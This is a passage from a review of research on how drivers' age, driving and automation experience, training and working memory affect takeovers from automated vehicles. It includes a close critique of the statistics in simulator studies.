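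Small samples can also hide real differences between age groups. With 17 younger and 18 older drivers, an age difference has to reach about 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, and with the 21 people Martinez and Huang tested, it has to reach about 0.9.

### How the measures treat a careful driver

Some measures of takeover quality reward caution and others penalise it. Resulting acceleration is

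√(maximum forwards or backwards acceleration² + maximum sideways acceleration²).

Suppose a driver brakes firmly, at 4 m/s², and then moves gently into the next lane with a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s². The score is √(4² + 1²), or 4.1. Another driver swerves around the obstacle at 3 m/s² without braking, for a score of 3.0. A lower score counts as a more stable takeover, so the second driver's takeover is rated as more stable than the first's.

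An older group that brakes early and hard can look worse on acceleration but better on time-to-collision, because braking increases time-to-collision. This may partly explain why Körber and colleagues' findings are much more favourable to older drivers than those of Pan and colleagues.

Average speed is just as ambiguous. Clark considers a takeover smooth if the driver's average speed is close to the automation's. The younger drivers did better by that standard, but the takeover happened on the approach to roadworks, where slowing down is sensible.

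### Sound compensation or a sign of difficulty?

Older people have good reason to compensate in their driving, and according to Li and colleagues some already do, for example by avoiding night driving, heavy traffic, bad weather and unfamiliar routes. A takeover removes most of these options, because the car determines when and where the driver must take over. The remaining options are to slow down and keep more distance.

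Slowing down gives drivers more time to respond. In Clark's simulator, a driver at the younger group's average speed reached the roadworks 6.8 seconds after taking over, while one at the older group's average speed took 8.5 seconds. That difference is larger than the 1.4 seconds by which older drivers lagged behind younger ones after reading aloud in Li and colleagues' experiment. Slowing down is therefore a rational response for drivers who know they now take longer to decide, and it may fully make up for the delay.

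In the Trinity College Dublin thesis *Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Khan (2025) found that older adults responded more slowly than younger ones in laboratory tasks but took over about as well in a driving simulator. Khan attributes their simulator performance to compensation, such as driving at a lower speed, and concludes that the results challenge assumptions about decline with age.

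But driving slowly can explain only part of such a result. The automation sets the speed until the driver takes over, so slowing down afterwards cannot make the first response quicker. If older adults also matched younger ones in response time, something else must have helped them. They may have watched the road more, as older adults did in the studies by Huang and Pitts, or the takeover may have depended less on quick thinking than the laboratory tasks did. Responding to a loud, expected alert is simple, and a person who is slower at complex choices can still do it as quickly.

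The main evidence that older drivers find takeover difficult, and are not just being cautious, is their rough braking and acceleration. A driver who slows down as a precaution can ease off the accelerator and brake lightly. Clark's older drivers braked hard and then accelerated hard, which looks more like overcorrection. Clark suggests that their low speeds may have resulted from hard braking by drivers who were not ready to take over. Older drivers who had been busier with other activities also tended to brake harder (4.46 metres per second squared, against 3.32 for the less busy), whereas general caution should not depend on what the driver was doing a moment earlier. However, this comparison involved nine people in each group and was not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

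Hard braking may also endanger other drivers. Clark points out that a sharp loss of speed can spread backwards through traffic and cause congestion, and a car following closely might run into the one that slowed. The experiments could hardly have shown these effects, because Clark's simulated highway had no other vehicles going in the driver's direction and the roads used by Li and colleagues were empty except for the stationary car.

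Clark's experiment did not compare how the same people brake after a period of automation and when they have been in control all along. If they brake just as hard for the same roadworks in manual driving, the braking is a habit and is little evidence about the takeover, but if they brake hard only after automation, the takeover is the likely cause. Average differences between age groups cannot replace this comparison.

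The two interpretations are also compatible, because drivers compensate when something has become harder, and the same braking can be both sensible and hurried. On present evidence, older drivers' caution seems to protect them fairly well when they have been able to watch the road and have space around them. It seems to protect them less when they have been reading and take over with a van close behind, because they start late and have less freedom to slow down.

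### The youngest drivers

Young drivers have a high crash risk in ordinary driving. Murzello attributes this to a riskier driving style and unsafe habits rather than to the declines that affect older people. Fast reactions do not correct either problem, and automation gives young drivers more opportunity to look away from the road.

When Clark let drivers choose their own activities, younger drivers used electronic devices far more, while older drivers mostly talked to the experimenter. The busiest younger drivers used a device ten times on average, for nearly 48 seconds each time. Younger drivers also looked away from the road more often. In Clark's thesis, they spent significantly longer on other activities overall, averaging about 340 seconds out of roughly 20 minutes of automation, compared with about 180 seconds for older drivers. Li and colleagues, however, describe the published version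 of this experiment as showing that older drivers were more likely to become heavily engaged in other activities.

These habits could cancel out the advantage of a faster response. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a younger driver who had been reading aloud took 3.10 seconds to take over, while an older driver who had been monitoring took 2.35. In Clark's experiment, younger drivers were busy 28 percent of the time and older drivers 15 percent. If being busy slowed them as much as reading aloud did, and requests came at random moments, the average takeover time would be 2.74 seconds for younger drivers and 2.67 for older ones. The average age difference would nearly disappear, although the slowest takeovers would still be those of older drivers who were busy.

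The calculation is only a rough illustration. Talking to a passenger, which older drivers mostly did, is probably less absorbing than reading aloud, and using a phone may be more absorbing for young drivers. The calculation still shows why an experiment that gives everyone the same task can be a poor guide to which age group is safer on the road, since it measures how each group copes with distraction but not how often they choose to be distracted.

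Young drivers' behaviour after taking over is also a concern. Clark's busiest younger drivers averaged 68 km/h on the way to the roadworks, compared with 62 km/h for the less busy ones. Clark offers two explanations. The busier drivers may have taken over more smoothly and so had no need to slow down, or they may enjoy excitement, a trait that earlier research has linked both to speeding and to doing other things at the wheel. The experiment did not measure that trait. If it is the explanation, the young people most likely to look away during automation are also the most likely to drive fast when they take over, and averages for the whole age group would understate their risk.

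These studies provide little evidence about teenagers who have just passed their driving test. The youngest participants were 18 for Clark and for Martinez and Huang, and 20 for Li and colleagues. The younger groups also extend to age 29 or 35, so they mix drivers still learning to anticipate hazards with others who have been driving for a decade or more.

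## What does experience change?

Driving experience (practice at driving manually) and automation experience (practice with the automation or with takeovers) could both help a driver take over. Experienced drivers seem better than novices at anticipating hazards after a takeover, but they do not take over sooner, and they may drive no more steadily if they have been looking away from the road. People who have used automation before tend to respond sooner and may notice more of their surroundings, but they also become more willing to look away from the road.

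### Regaining awareness in less than eight seconds

Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016) point out in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness* that the estimate of eight seconds for drivers to become as aware as manual drivers is based on people aged 18 to 22. People that young have had little time to learn where hazards tend to appear, so Wright and colleagues ran a similar simulator experiment with middle-aged drivers. It again compared manual driving with takeovers 4 to 12 seconds before a latent hazard.

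The middle-aged drivers anticipated a larger share of the hazards than the younger drivers had, and their anticipation reached the level seen in manual driving sooner. Eight seconds is therefore probably too long an estimate for experienced drivers.

It is less certain that driving experience caused the difference, because the researchers used age as a stand-in for it. A person of 45 may also be more cautious than a student of 20, or less willing to ignore the road when an experimenter tells them to. Testing middle-aged people who had recently learned to drive would help separate the effects of age and experience.

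The result also depends on which manual drivers are used for comparison. Suppose experienced drivers anticipate 80 percent of hazards in manual driving and young drivers anticipate 60 percent. An experienced driver who anticipates 65 percent after six seconds' notice does better than young manual drivers but much worse than experienced manual drivers. For safety, the number of hazards a driver misses matters more than how quickly the driver returns to their usual level.

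### The same takeover time, but less steady driving

*Are novice drivers competent to take over control from level 3 automated vehicles?* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) compared how 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers handled the car in a simulator, with a time budget of five or seven seconds for each takeover. Some takeovers followed a visual search task that kept drivers' eyes off the road.

Novices switched off the automation about as soon as experienced drivers did, and their minimum time-to-collision was similar. However, they drove considerably less steadily while avoiding the hazard, mainly in how they controlled their speed. With 24 people in each group, a difference has to reach about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so novices could still be slightly slower to take over or come slightly closer to a collision.

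The search task made experienced drivers much less steady but had no such effect on novices, so experienced drivers were no steadier than novices after it. One explanation is that experienced drivers normally plan their braking from what they have already seen. If they have been looking at a screen, they have nothing to plan from and must react in a hurry, as novices do. Another is that novices were already so unsteady that the task could hardly make them worse.

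Driving experience may help little when drivers have their eyes off the road, as Level 3 allows. It should help more at Level 2, provided that drivers watch the road as they are supposed to.

This is compatible with the result from Wright's team, who measured whether drivers looked towards hidden hazards. An experienced driver could know where to look after a takeover and still brake unevenly.

### Knowing what usually happens next

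Researchers usually explain the benefit of driving experience by saying that it teaches drivers what to expect. Suppose a driver in the overtaking lane of a motorway sees a car in the next lane closing in on a slow lorry. That car will soon have to brake or pull out. An experienced driver may realise this from the shrinking gap, several seconds before the car's indicator comes on.

In *Anticipatory Driving in Automated Vehicles*, He, DeGuzman and Donmez used this scene and three others to test 16 experienced and 16 novice drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. Half of each group also had a touchscreen task, finding matching phrases in a list, which they could do whenever they liked. The researchers recorded whether drivers acted, for example by braking, before the event became obvious. They also counted preparations, such as moving a foot to the pedal or hovering a finger over the button that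 switched the automation off.

Drivers acted or prepared early in 38 of the 128 scenes, and the odds of doing so were 2.92 times as high for experienced drivers as for novices. If novices did so in 20 percent of scenes, experienced drivers would do so in about 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 22 to 65 percent).

Experienced drivers did not look at the cues significantly sooner or longer than novices, so He and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers were better at interpreting what they saw. In manual driving, experienced drivers look at such cues more than novices do, perhaps because novices are busy with the wheel and pedals. Automation frees novices from that work, but they still have to know what the cues mean.

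This explanation fits Endsley's model well, but there are several reasons for doubt:

- Experienced drivers spent 8 percentage points more of their time looking at the cues, with a confidence interval from −1 to 16. They may really have looked more.
- When the researchers counted only actions and left out preparations, the two groups did not differ significantly.
- The automation could handle all four events, and the researchers had told drivers to intervene only when necessary. A novice who predicted the lane change and left the braking to the car would count as having anticipated nothing.
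- Experienced drivers were less complacent about everyday machines such as cash machines, by one point on a five-point scale. They may have got ready because they trusted the car less.

The touchscreen task delayed drivers' first look at the cues by 2.7 seconds and cut the odds of an early response to about a third. Unlike Chen and colleagues, the Toronto team found no sign that a task hurt experienced drivers more than novices, though eight people in each combination of experience and task is too few to be sure. Drivers could also put this task aside, and once the cues appeared, experienced drivers cut their rate of long glances at the touchscreen by 47 percent, while novices showed no significant change. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), but if it is real, knowing when to look up from a task is part of experienced drivers' skill.

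An alert that shows drivers what to look for might partly make up for inexperience. The young drivers in the experiment by Knodler and colleagues had been driving for an average of only 3.9 years, yet they noticed more than nine in ten hazards after an alert with a picture of the hazard. The experiment had no experienced group, so we do not know whether the picture narrowed the gap between inexperienced and experienced drivers.

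### Years licensed and distance driven

Researchers measure driving experience by how long people have held a licence, how far they drive, or both. These measures can rank the same people differently. Someone who has held a licence for 20 years and driven 3,000 km a year has covered 60,000 km, less than half the 125,000 km covered by someone who has driven 25,000 km a year for five years.

The studies also use different cutoffs to separate more experienced drivers from less experienced ones. *Effects of gender, age, experience, and practice on driver reaction and acceptance* (Muslim, Itoh and colleagues, 2021) grouped people licensed for one year with people licensed for 24 years.

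| Study | Less experienced group | More experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Aged 18 to 22, from an earlier experiment | Middle-aged |
| He and colleagues | Licensed under 3 years and under 10,000 km in the past year; average age 21 | Licensed over 8 years and over 20,000 km in the past year; average age 38 |
| Muslim and colleagues | Licensed 1 to 24 years; under 45 | Licensed more than 25 years; over 45 |

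Annual distance has the clear advantage of reflecting recent practice. A retired sales representative may have driven a million kilometres but hardly drive now. Schnebelen and colleagues found in *Highly automated driving* (2025) that annual distance predicted success in a critical takeover, while years licensed and age did not.

People partly choose how far they drive, and those who find driving difficult may avoid it, so a link between distance and good takeovers may only partly reflect the benefit of practice. Distance also depends on the kind of road. A motorway commuter who averages 100 km/h covers 20,000 km in 200 hours, while a city driver who averages 30 km/h covers 6,000 km in the same time and probably meets far more junctions and pedestrians.

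### Could automation wear away manual skill?

Distance driven will become a poorer measure of practice as cars do more of the driving. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), an American road safety charity, reports that people who used Level 2 in everyday driving for six to eight weeks had it switched on more than 70 percent of the time. Someone who drives 20,000 km a year and used it for 70 percent of that distance would drive only 6,000 km manually, which is below the limit that He and colleagues set for novices.

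Drivers may lose skill through lack of use, and then have to take over in the situations that the automation cannot handle. Pilots face a similar problem, but Muslim and colleagues point out that pilots are highly trained to cope with sudden changes in workload. Drivers are less qualified, and things happen faster on the road.

There is little direct evidence on how serious the problem is. Studies of people getting used to Level 2 have lasted a month or two, too short to show the decline of a skill built up over decades. Drivers in the AAA Foundation's study were less likely to use the automation when driving was more demanding, so they may have kept up their practice where it matters most. But they would have lost practice on easy stretches of motorway, where a takeover can still be difficult at 110 km/h with a van close behind.

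New drivers are a separate concern because they may never acquire the skill. He and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Young and Stanton in which a steering aid helped novices to control their speed and following distance more smoothly, but did not help more experienced drivers. This benefits novices while the aid is on, but we would need to know how they drive without it after a year or two, compared with people who learned without any automation. Years licensed would be a particularly misleading measure of experience for people who learned with automation, because they could hold a licence for ten years and have done little manual driving after the first year.

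### Practice with the automation

The experiment by Muslim and colleagues is one of the few that include both kinds of experience. Forty people aged 22 to 69 used a simulated traffic-jam chauffeur, a conditional automation system for speeds of up to 60 km/h. Half of them had used automated driving in the previous three months. After five minutes, the car came up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h and slowed down, while the next lane was still moving at 60 km/h. Each person tried four versions of the system:

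- One only slowed down and left the driver to decide what to do.
- One also suggested that the driver take over and change lanes.
- One offered to change lanes itself if the driver pressed a button.
- One announced that it would change lanes in six seconds unless the driver stopped it.

Drivers who had used automation before reacted sooner, measured from the first display of slow traffic until they touched the wheel, a pedal or the button. Average reaction times ranged from 4.66 seconds, for practised women over 45 with the version that suggested a takeover, to 10.83 seconds, for unpractised men under 45 with the version that only slowed down. Nobody would have crashed by doing nothing, so these times are weak evidence of how fast people respond in an emergency. Practice, age and gender had no significant effect on which action drivers took first, and most drivers wanted to leave the queue.

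The statistics are hard to trust, however. Gender has a significant effect on reaction time in the results section but none in the discussion. The reported test values also imply that practice explained 49 percent of the variation between drivers, gender 46 percent, and age with driving experience 42 percent. These add up to 137 percent, but the total cannot exceed 100 percent in a balanced experiment like this one, with five people in every combination of the three factors. If all three tests used drivers' average times, at least one of the values must be wrong.

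The researchers also did not assign people at random to the practised group, so these drivers may have differed in other ways, such as their interest in technology. Practice probably still makes a difference, because a driver who has heard the alert before knows what it means and what to do. Muslim and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which familiarity affected takeovers, including one by Hergeth and colleagues (2017) on people who already knew about takeover requests.

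Some of this may come from expecting the next request rather than from skill. In a 2014 study by Merat and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, drivers steered more steadily after the automation switched off on a regular schedule than after it switched off unpredictably. In many simulator experiments, takeovers come every few minutes, so participants soon learn to expect them and may start looking up before the alert. The owner of a Level 3 car could go weeks without a request, then receive one while absorbed in a film. Averages from experiments with repeated takeovers may therefore overstate how prepared that driver is.

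A fairer test would measure drivers' first takeover separately, then measure another by the same drivers several weeks later. If they were still faster than first-time users, their learning would have lasted.

### What familiar drivers notice

Experience with Level 2 can also help drivers keep track of the road. *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022) describes a road experiment in the United States in which people drove a Mercedes-Benz for an hour. Three times, another car overtook them with an oversized pink teddy bear on the back. After the drive, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed the bear.

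People who already knew Level 2 systems, all of whom drove with the system on, remembered the bear best. Among people new to Level 2, those who drove with the system on generally remembered the bear less well than those who drove with it off. Mueller and colleagues also found that drivers with better recall spread their gaze more widely over the road. Surprisingly, these drivers also reported more mind wandering, perhaps because they had enough attention for both the road and their own thoughts.

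Mueller and colleagues report in a 2021 preprint on the experiment that the 31 participants had similar driving experience in all three groups, averaging 24 to 31 years. The difference between the groups therefore probably does not come from practice at manual driving. The bear stayed in view for about 30 seconds each time, yet eight participants did not remember it at all, and only seven remembered both the bear and how often it had appeared.

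The preprint offers the plausible explanation that new users have to keep checking the car's speed and lane position, which takes attention away from the rest of the road. Familiar users know what the car normally does, so they can look around. Other studies fit this explanation. Larsson and colleagues (2014) found that people familiar with adaptive cruise control were better at intervening when it reached its limits. DeGuzman and colleagues (2020) found that drivers looked at the road more when gaps in the lane markings could make the steering fail.

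However, the bear experiment had no group of familiar users who drove with the system off. People who own or regularly drive such cars may be more observant, and might have noticed the bear just as well while driving manually. The experiment therefore cannot show that the automation helped them. It gives better evidence that new users did worse with the system on, because both groups in that comparison were new to it, but the comparison involved only 20 people.

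### Why familiar drivers look away more

Drivers who are familiar with a system need less attention to supervise the car, and many turn their spare attention to something other than the road. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month. At first, they showed little or no more sign of disengagement with the system on than when driving manually. According to corrected figures, after a month with the system they were more than three times as likely to show such signs as at the beginning, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

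Ratios like these can come from small numbers. If drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of the time at first, 17 times as much would be only 8.5 percent. With ten drivers, one or two of them could also account for much of the change. But the AAA Foundation found a similar trend. After six weeks of getting used to Level 2 automation, drivers paid significantly less attention to driving while it was on, at least in the simpler of two driving environments. In everyday use, system warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Drivers used the automation for about the same share of the time throughout, so more use is unlikely to explain the extra warnings.

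With experience, drivers also become better at satisfying a system's attention reminders rather than at supervising it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that the longer people used a Level 2 system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again after a reminder stopped.

The usual explanation is over-trust. The review for the Department for Transport found that trust generally grows with familiarity, and that drivers who overestimate the system tend to pay less attention and are more likely to misuse it, for example by using a phone. The growth in trust is understandable, since each uneventful trip seems to confirm that the system works.

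But uneventful trips are poor evidence about rare failures. If no failure has occurred in n hours, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n per hour. A driver who has used a system for 300 hours without a dangerous failure can therefore rule out only rates above about one in 100 hours. For someone who drives an hour a day, that rate would mean three or four dangerous failures a year. Many drivers probably feel they can stop watching after 300 uneventful hours, but that record is not enough to show that it is safe.

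The two sets of findings are compatible. The bear experiment measured what people noticed during an hour's drive in an unfamiliar car, with cameras on them and little reason to pick up a phone. The month-long study recorded what people chose to do once the system was part of their everyday life. In a case study published in 2017, Endsley drove a Tesla for six months and noticed both effects in herself. According to the preprint on the bear experiment, she felt more aware of the road with Autopilot on, but also called the system an "enabler" of bad habits. Drivers who are used to the system may therefore supervise it better than beginners when they make an effort, but worse when they don't.

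### Teaching drivers to take over

Training could give drivers some of the benefits of familiarity without the months of uneventful driving that can make them overconfident. The review for the Department for Transport lists several proposals, including explaining how the systems work, making drivers aware of the gaps in their own knowledge and giving them hands-on practice. These address different problems, so a method that helps with one may not help with another.

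Written instructions can tell drivers what the system cannot do. Forster and colleagues (2019, cited in Muslim and colleagues) found that both an owner's manual and an interactive tutorial helped people form an accurate idea of the automation. But a driver who knows that a system ignores stationary cars may still fail to notice one. In practical training, drivers can also rehearse finding the button and taking the wheel, and feel how the car behaves when the steering support stops.

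Practice of this kind should make drivers respond sooner, but it does not necessarily improve where they look. Responding sooner could even be a disadvantage. Suppose a driver needs seven seconds after the request to find the other cars, and training cuts takeover time from three seconds to two. The driver is then in control for five seconds without knowing what is around the car, instead of four. The faster takeover is worthwhile if the hazard is straight ahead and the driver should brake. If the driver has to change lanes, spending an extra second looking might be safer than steering earlier.

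Training therefore needs to cover searching for hazards as well as putting hands back on the wheel. He and colleagues suggest teaching drivers to identify and interpret the cues that precede traffic events, such as the shrinking gap behind a slow lorry. This would teach novices some of what experienced drivers have learned over the years. To test whether the training works, researchers would have to track trained drivers' eyes after a takeover in scenes they had not seen during training.

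Drivers may also need to experience a failure. Before their main experiment, He and colleagues made participants recite the automation's limits until they got them right. They then gave participants a practice drive in which the car ahead braked too hard for the automation to handle, without telling them beforehand. Few new-car buyers get similar training. It would probably do more than a manual to counter the false reassurance of uneventful trips, although drivers may forget a single staged failure after a few months of smooth driving.

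## What does working memory contribute?

Drivers with greater working memory capacity probably handle takeovers a little better, but few researchers have tested this. In a French simulator experiment, drivers who could remember longer sequences of positions were more likely to avoid a crash. A Japanese experiment found a weak link between memory and steady steering. A Chinese experiment reported large differences between older drivers with higher and lower capacity, but the lower group apparently had only four members. Working memory could help by letting drivers build a fuller picture of the traffic, but none of the three experiments tested this explanation.

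### The memory tests

The Corsi task tests memory for positions. Squares light up one after another on a grid, and the person repeats the sequence. The sequence grows by one square after each correct answer, and the score is the length of the longest one the person gets right.

The n-back task tests how well people update what they are holding in mind. They see or hear a series of items and respond when the current one matches the one n steps earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, T, K, R, T, they should respond only to the third letter, which matches the first. Someone who responds to the last letter has failed to discard the earlier T, which came three steps before. A 0-back task only requires people to recognise a fixed letter, so it hardly uses memory.

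In the operation span task, people check simple sums while remembering a list. They might decide whether 3 × 2 + 1 = 8, see the letter F, then repeat with another sum and letter. After several rounds, they recall the letters in order. The task combines storage with processing, so it comes closest to the usual definition of working memory capacity.

Psychologists disagree about what working memory capacity is. *Regulating Memory Use* describes an older view of it as a limit on how much people can hold in mind at once, and a newer view that links it to controlling attention and resisting distraction. The paper also notes that researchers tell people in laboratory tests to remember as much as they can, while in most everyday activities people choose how much to keep in mind. A driver with poor working memory can check the mirror again instead of remembering what was in it, but each extra glance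 takes time during a takeover.

### Keeping several cars in mind

A driver with a stopped car ahead and two cars approaching from behind must remember the position and speed of all three while deciding what to do. A driver with less working memory capacity may have forgotten the first car's position and speed by the time they find the third.

Drivers seem to forget some vehicles soon after looking at them. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The ‘Saw but Forgot’ error*, had people drive up to simulated junctions and report what was approaching. They failed to report between 13 and 18 percent of motorcycles, often after looking straight at them. How long they had looked at a motorcycle made no difference to whether they reported it. They were more likely to leave one out if they had searched elsewhere afterwards, or if more time had passed before they pulled out, which suggests forgetting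 more than a failure to see. The participants were driving manually, and the finding concerns forgetting in general, not differences between people.

Several small studies link differences in working memory to situation awareness. *Situation Awareness* (1996) reported that drivers' awareness in a simulator correlated with their working memory and their psychomotor abilities, which coordinate perception and movement. In *The Effect of Driver Cognitive Abilities and Distractions in Situation Awareness* (2016), 16 people drove manually until another vehicle turned into their lane. Working memory and visual skills appeared to support their situation awareness afterwards.

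In *The Effects of of Working Memory Capacity on Situation Awareness During Takeover*, He and Li (2025) had 26 people respond to a sudden incident after 25 minutes of simulated automated driving. Those with high working memory capacity, measured by operation span, did better on SAGAT's questions about the frozen scene. Part of this result may come from SAGAT's reliance on memory, but high-capacity drivers also made more fixations and scanned more of the scene, and these eye movement measures do not depend on recall.

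Verbal and spatial working memory may also play different roles. *Effects of Conversation on Situation Awareness and Working Memory in Simulated Driving* (Heenan, Herdman and colleagues, 2014) cites research in which a verbal memory task made drivers less aware of vehicles behind them, while a spatial memory task made them less aware of vehicles ahead. Drivers may therefore keep track of a car in the mirror partly in words, such as "one behind, on the left". If so, a spatial test like the Corsi task would not measure all of the working memory they need.

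### One critical takeover for 113 drivers

In *Highly automated driving*, the largest of the three takeover experiments, Schnebelen and colleagues gave 113 people aged 20 to 60 a single critical takeover at Level 3. The simulated car followed another at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dual carriageway while the driver read a scrolling text on a side screen for about six minutes. Two seconds after the text stopped, the car ahead moved left and revealed a stationary vehicle. The simulator then issued a takeover request with a time budget of eight seconds.

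Two faster cars were approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h. The first was visible in the mirror until it entered the blind spot three seconds after the request. Drivers therefore had five seconds from the end of the text to notice it and judge its speed.

Sixty-three drivers avoided a collision and 50 crashed, most of the latter into the first fast car. Of the successful drivers, 41 stopped or slowed down a lot and changed lanes behind both cars, while 22 moved into the gap between them. The researchers excluded five other people because of technical problems or improper manoeuvres, such as losing control or not responding, so the true failure rate may have been slightly higher.

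Straight after the drive, participants saw a map showing only their own car and the obstacle. They added the vehicles they had seen at the moment of the request and marked each one as faster, slower or the same speed. They could score one point for each of the two fast cars and one for the car that had been in front. Successful drivers scored significantly higher (p = 0.04). However, drivers who braked would have watched both fast cars go past, which may have helped them fill in the map.

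Participants also took nine tests of memory, attention and coordination, which produced 12 measures. When each measure was analyzed separately, only two differed significantly between the drivers who succeeded and those who crashed. Successful drivers had higher Corsi scores (p = 0.03) and were slower to cancel a response they had already begun (p = 0.04). Neither difference remains significant after correction for the 12 comparisons. If all 12 measures were independent and unrelated to success, at least one would still reach p < 0.05 about 46 percent of the time.

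The difference in Corsi scores was also modest, at about 0.43 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen successful driver would outscore a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 62 percent of the time.

### What the coefficients mean

Schnebelen and colleagues then looked for the combination of measures that best predicted success. They added age, years licensed and annual distance to the 12 test measures and compared models for all 32,767 possible combinations. The model they chose has five predictors and classifies about 71 percent of the drivers correctly.

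The paper treats each coefficient as changing the probability of success. In a logistic model, however, a coefficient changes the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. Overall, the odds of success were 63 ÷ 50, or 1.26. The Corsi coefficient is 0.45 for each standard deviation, so a driver one standard deviation above average has odds of

1.26 × e^0.45 = 1.26 × 1.57 ≈ 1.98.

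Odds of 1.98 correspond to a probability of 1.98 ÷ 2.98, or 66 percent, compared with 56 percent for the whole group. In the paper, the effect is instead given as a 56 percent increase in the probability of success, which would raise it from 56 to 87 percent. A second standard deviation would raise it to an impossible 137 percent.

The table applies the same calculation to all five predictors, starting each time from 56 percent and holding the other four constant.

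| Predictor | One standard deviation | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corsi score | 2 levels | 0.45 | 1.57 | 66% |
| Following a moving target with a mouse | 8.9 percentage points | 0.35 | 1.42 | 64% |
| Distance driven per year | 17,584 km | 0.22 | 1.25 | 61% |
| Accuracy at ignoring distracting arrows | 2.8 percentage points | −0.36 | 0.70 | 47% |
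| Speed at cancelling a response | 39 milliseconds | −0.42 | 0.66 | 45% |

An increase from 56 to 66 percent would still be useful, but it is uncertain. With so many models to choose from, some will fit well by luck. The researchers checked for this by shuffling the data 10,000 times, and no shuffled version predicted success as well as the real data. But they seem to have shuffled only the five predictors they had already chosen, without repeating the search. The check therefore shows that these five predict success in this sample better than random numbers would, but it does not account for the luck in choosing them.

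Another reason for caution about memory is that Schnebelen and colleagues also gave participants an n-back test, and the final model included neither of its two measures. The model also left out a test in which people followed four moving balls among eight, although this seems closer than the Corsi task to keeping track of traffic. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that the ball test is easier in one respect, because people know where the targets are at the start, whereas a driver who has been reading must build a picture of the traffic almost from scratch. That is plausible, but the result supports a role for one measure of spatial memory more than for working memory as a whole.

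### A weak link with steady steering

*Age-related effects of executive function on takeover performance in automated driving* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared 35 drivers under 35 with 35 drivers over 65. It tested three executive functions (the mental processes that control thought and action): updating working memory, inhibiting responses and shifting between tasks.

For updating, participants did a letter n-back task. The age groups were almost equally accurate at 0-back, but at 2-back the older group got 75 percent right and the younger group 90 percent. For inhibition, they did a Simon task, pressing a left or right button according to the colour of a circle while ignoring which side it appeared on. For shifting, they judged digits by one of two rules. Just after the rule changed, older participants took an average of 224 milliseconds longer to respond, and younger ones 156 milliseconds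 longer.

In the driving simulator, a Level 3 car was travelling at 90 km/h when the car in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary truck 100 metres ahead. The driver had four seconds to take over and change lanes, with other cars spaced 50 metres apart in the next lane. Each person did this with and without a listening task, which required them to press a button whenever they heard a particular letter while the car was driving itself.

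Peng and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which combines measures that tend to vary together, on nine measures from the tests. They kept five components and correlated each with two driving measures, steering variability and time-to-collision at the lane change, with and without the listening task. Two of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one on average.

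Without the listening task, people who were less accurate at n-back steered less steadily (r = 0.26, about 7 percent of the variation in steering). With 70 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.47. With the listening task, people who lost less time when the rule changed steered more steadily (r = −0.29, about 8 percent of the variation). No component was significantly related to time-to-collision. The correlations combine the two age groups, so age could explain part of them.

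The first result may not be about memory alone. People who scored high on the "updating" component were less accurate but faster at n-back, and they made more mistakes at shifting. They may have been rushing their answers, in which case the correlation could mean that people who rush also steer abruptly.

Peng and colleagues conclude that accuracy in updating may matter more than speed, which they attribute to drivers having a relatively sufficient time budget. But they chose the four-second budget to put drivers under pressure, and it is shorter than the 4.5 to 7.5 seconds common in earlier experiments.

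The correlation for shifting was −0.22 without the listening task and −0.29 with it. Only the second is statistically significant, but the two are far too close to show that shifting matters more after a non-driving task.

Studies of manual driving have similarly linked working memory more clearly to steering than to crashes. *Executive Function Capacities, Negative Driving Behavior and Crashes in Young Drivers*, a review, cites work by Ross and colleagues in which young drivers with poorer working memory swerved more but did not have more collisions or respond worse to hazards. It also cites a study by Starkey and Isler in which better working memory was associated with more self-reported risky driving, at least among some young people. Better working memory may improve drivers' control of the car without making them more careful.

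### Could good inhibition be a disadvantage?

Surprisingly, Schnebelen and colleagues found that people who were better at inhibition crashed more often. In one test, participants had to name the direction of an arrow while ignoring the arrows on either side. In another, they had to cancel a key press when an arrow turned red. Doing better on either test lowered the predicted chance of success. The paper's conclusion mistakenly gives the opposite finding in one sentence, but the results are clear.

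Inhibition lets a driver ignore distractions or stop a mistaken movement, so one would expect it to help. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that good inhibitors used it to ignore the moving traffic beside the text they were reading. They may have kept looking at the side screen after the takeover request, as some drivers did in an earlier experiment with the same kind of takeover. Even after looking up, they may have concentrated on the road ahead and ignored the mirrors as a distraction.

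If so, the disadvantage comes from following the experimenter's instructions well. The same people might focus less on reading in their own cars, where nobody has told them to read. The researchers also had no eye-tracking data to check this explanation.

Drivers can keep thinking about the previous task after a takeover, a problem some psychologists call attention residue. *Will drivers cognitively disengage from previous tasks following scheduled takeovers?* (2026) found that self-reported attention residue was related to drivers' motivation, how often their minds wandered while driving and how demanding the driving was. So mentally disengaging from a task involves more than the ability that inhibition tests measure.

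The finding may also be due to chance. On the arrow test, one standard deviation was 2.8 percentage points, or about two mistakes in 80 trials. The other test had only about 16 trials in which the arrow turned red, too few for a precise estimate of how fast someone can cancel a response. Random error in such scores usually hides real differences, but with so many measures it can also produce a false one.

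Peng and colleagues found no significant link between inhibition and takeover performance. Their Simon task was easy, and the older group did not differ significantly from the younger one in how much the circle's position slowed them down. Their drivers were also listening, so they could watch the road during automation and had no need to shut it out.

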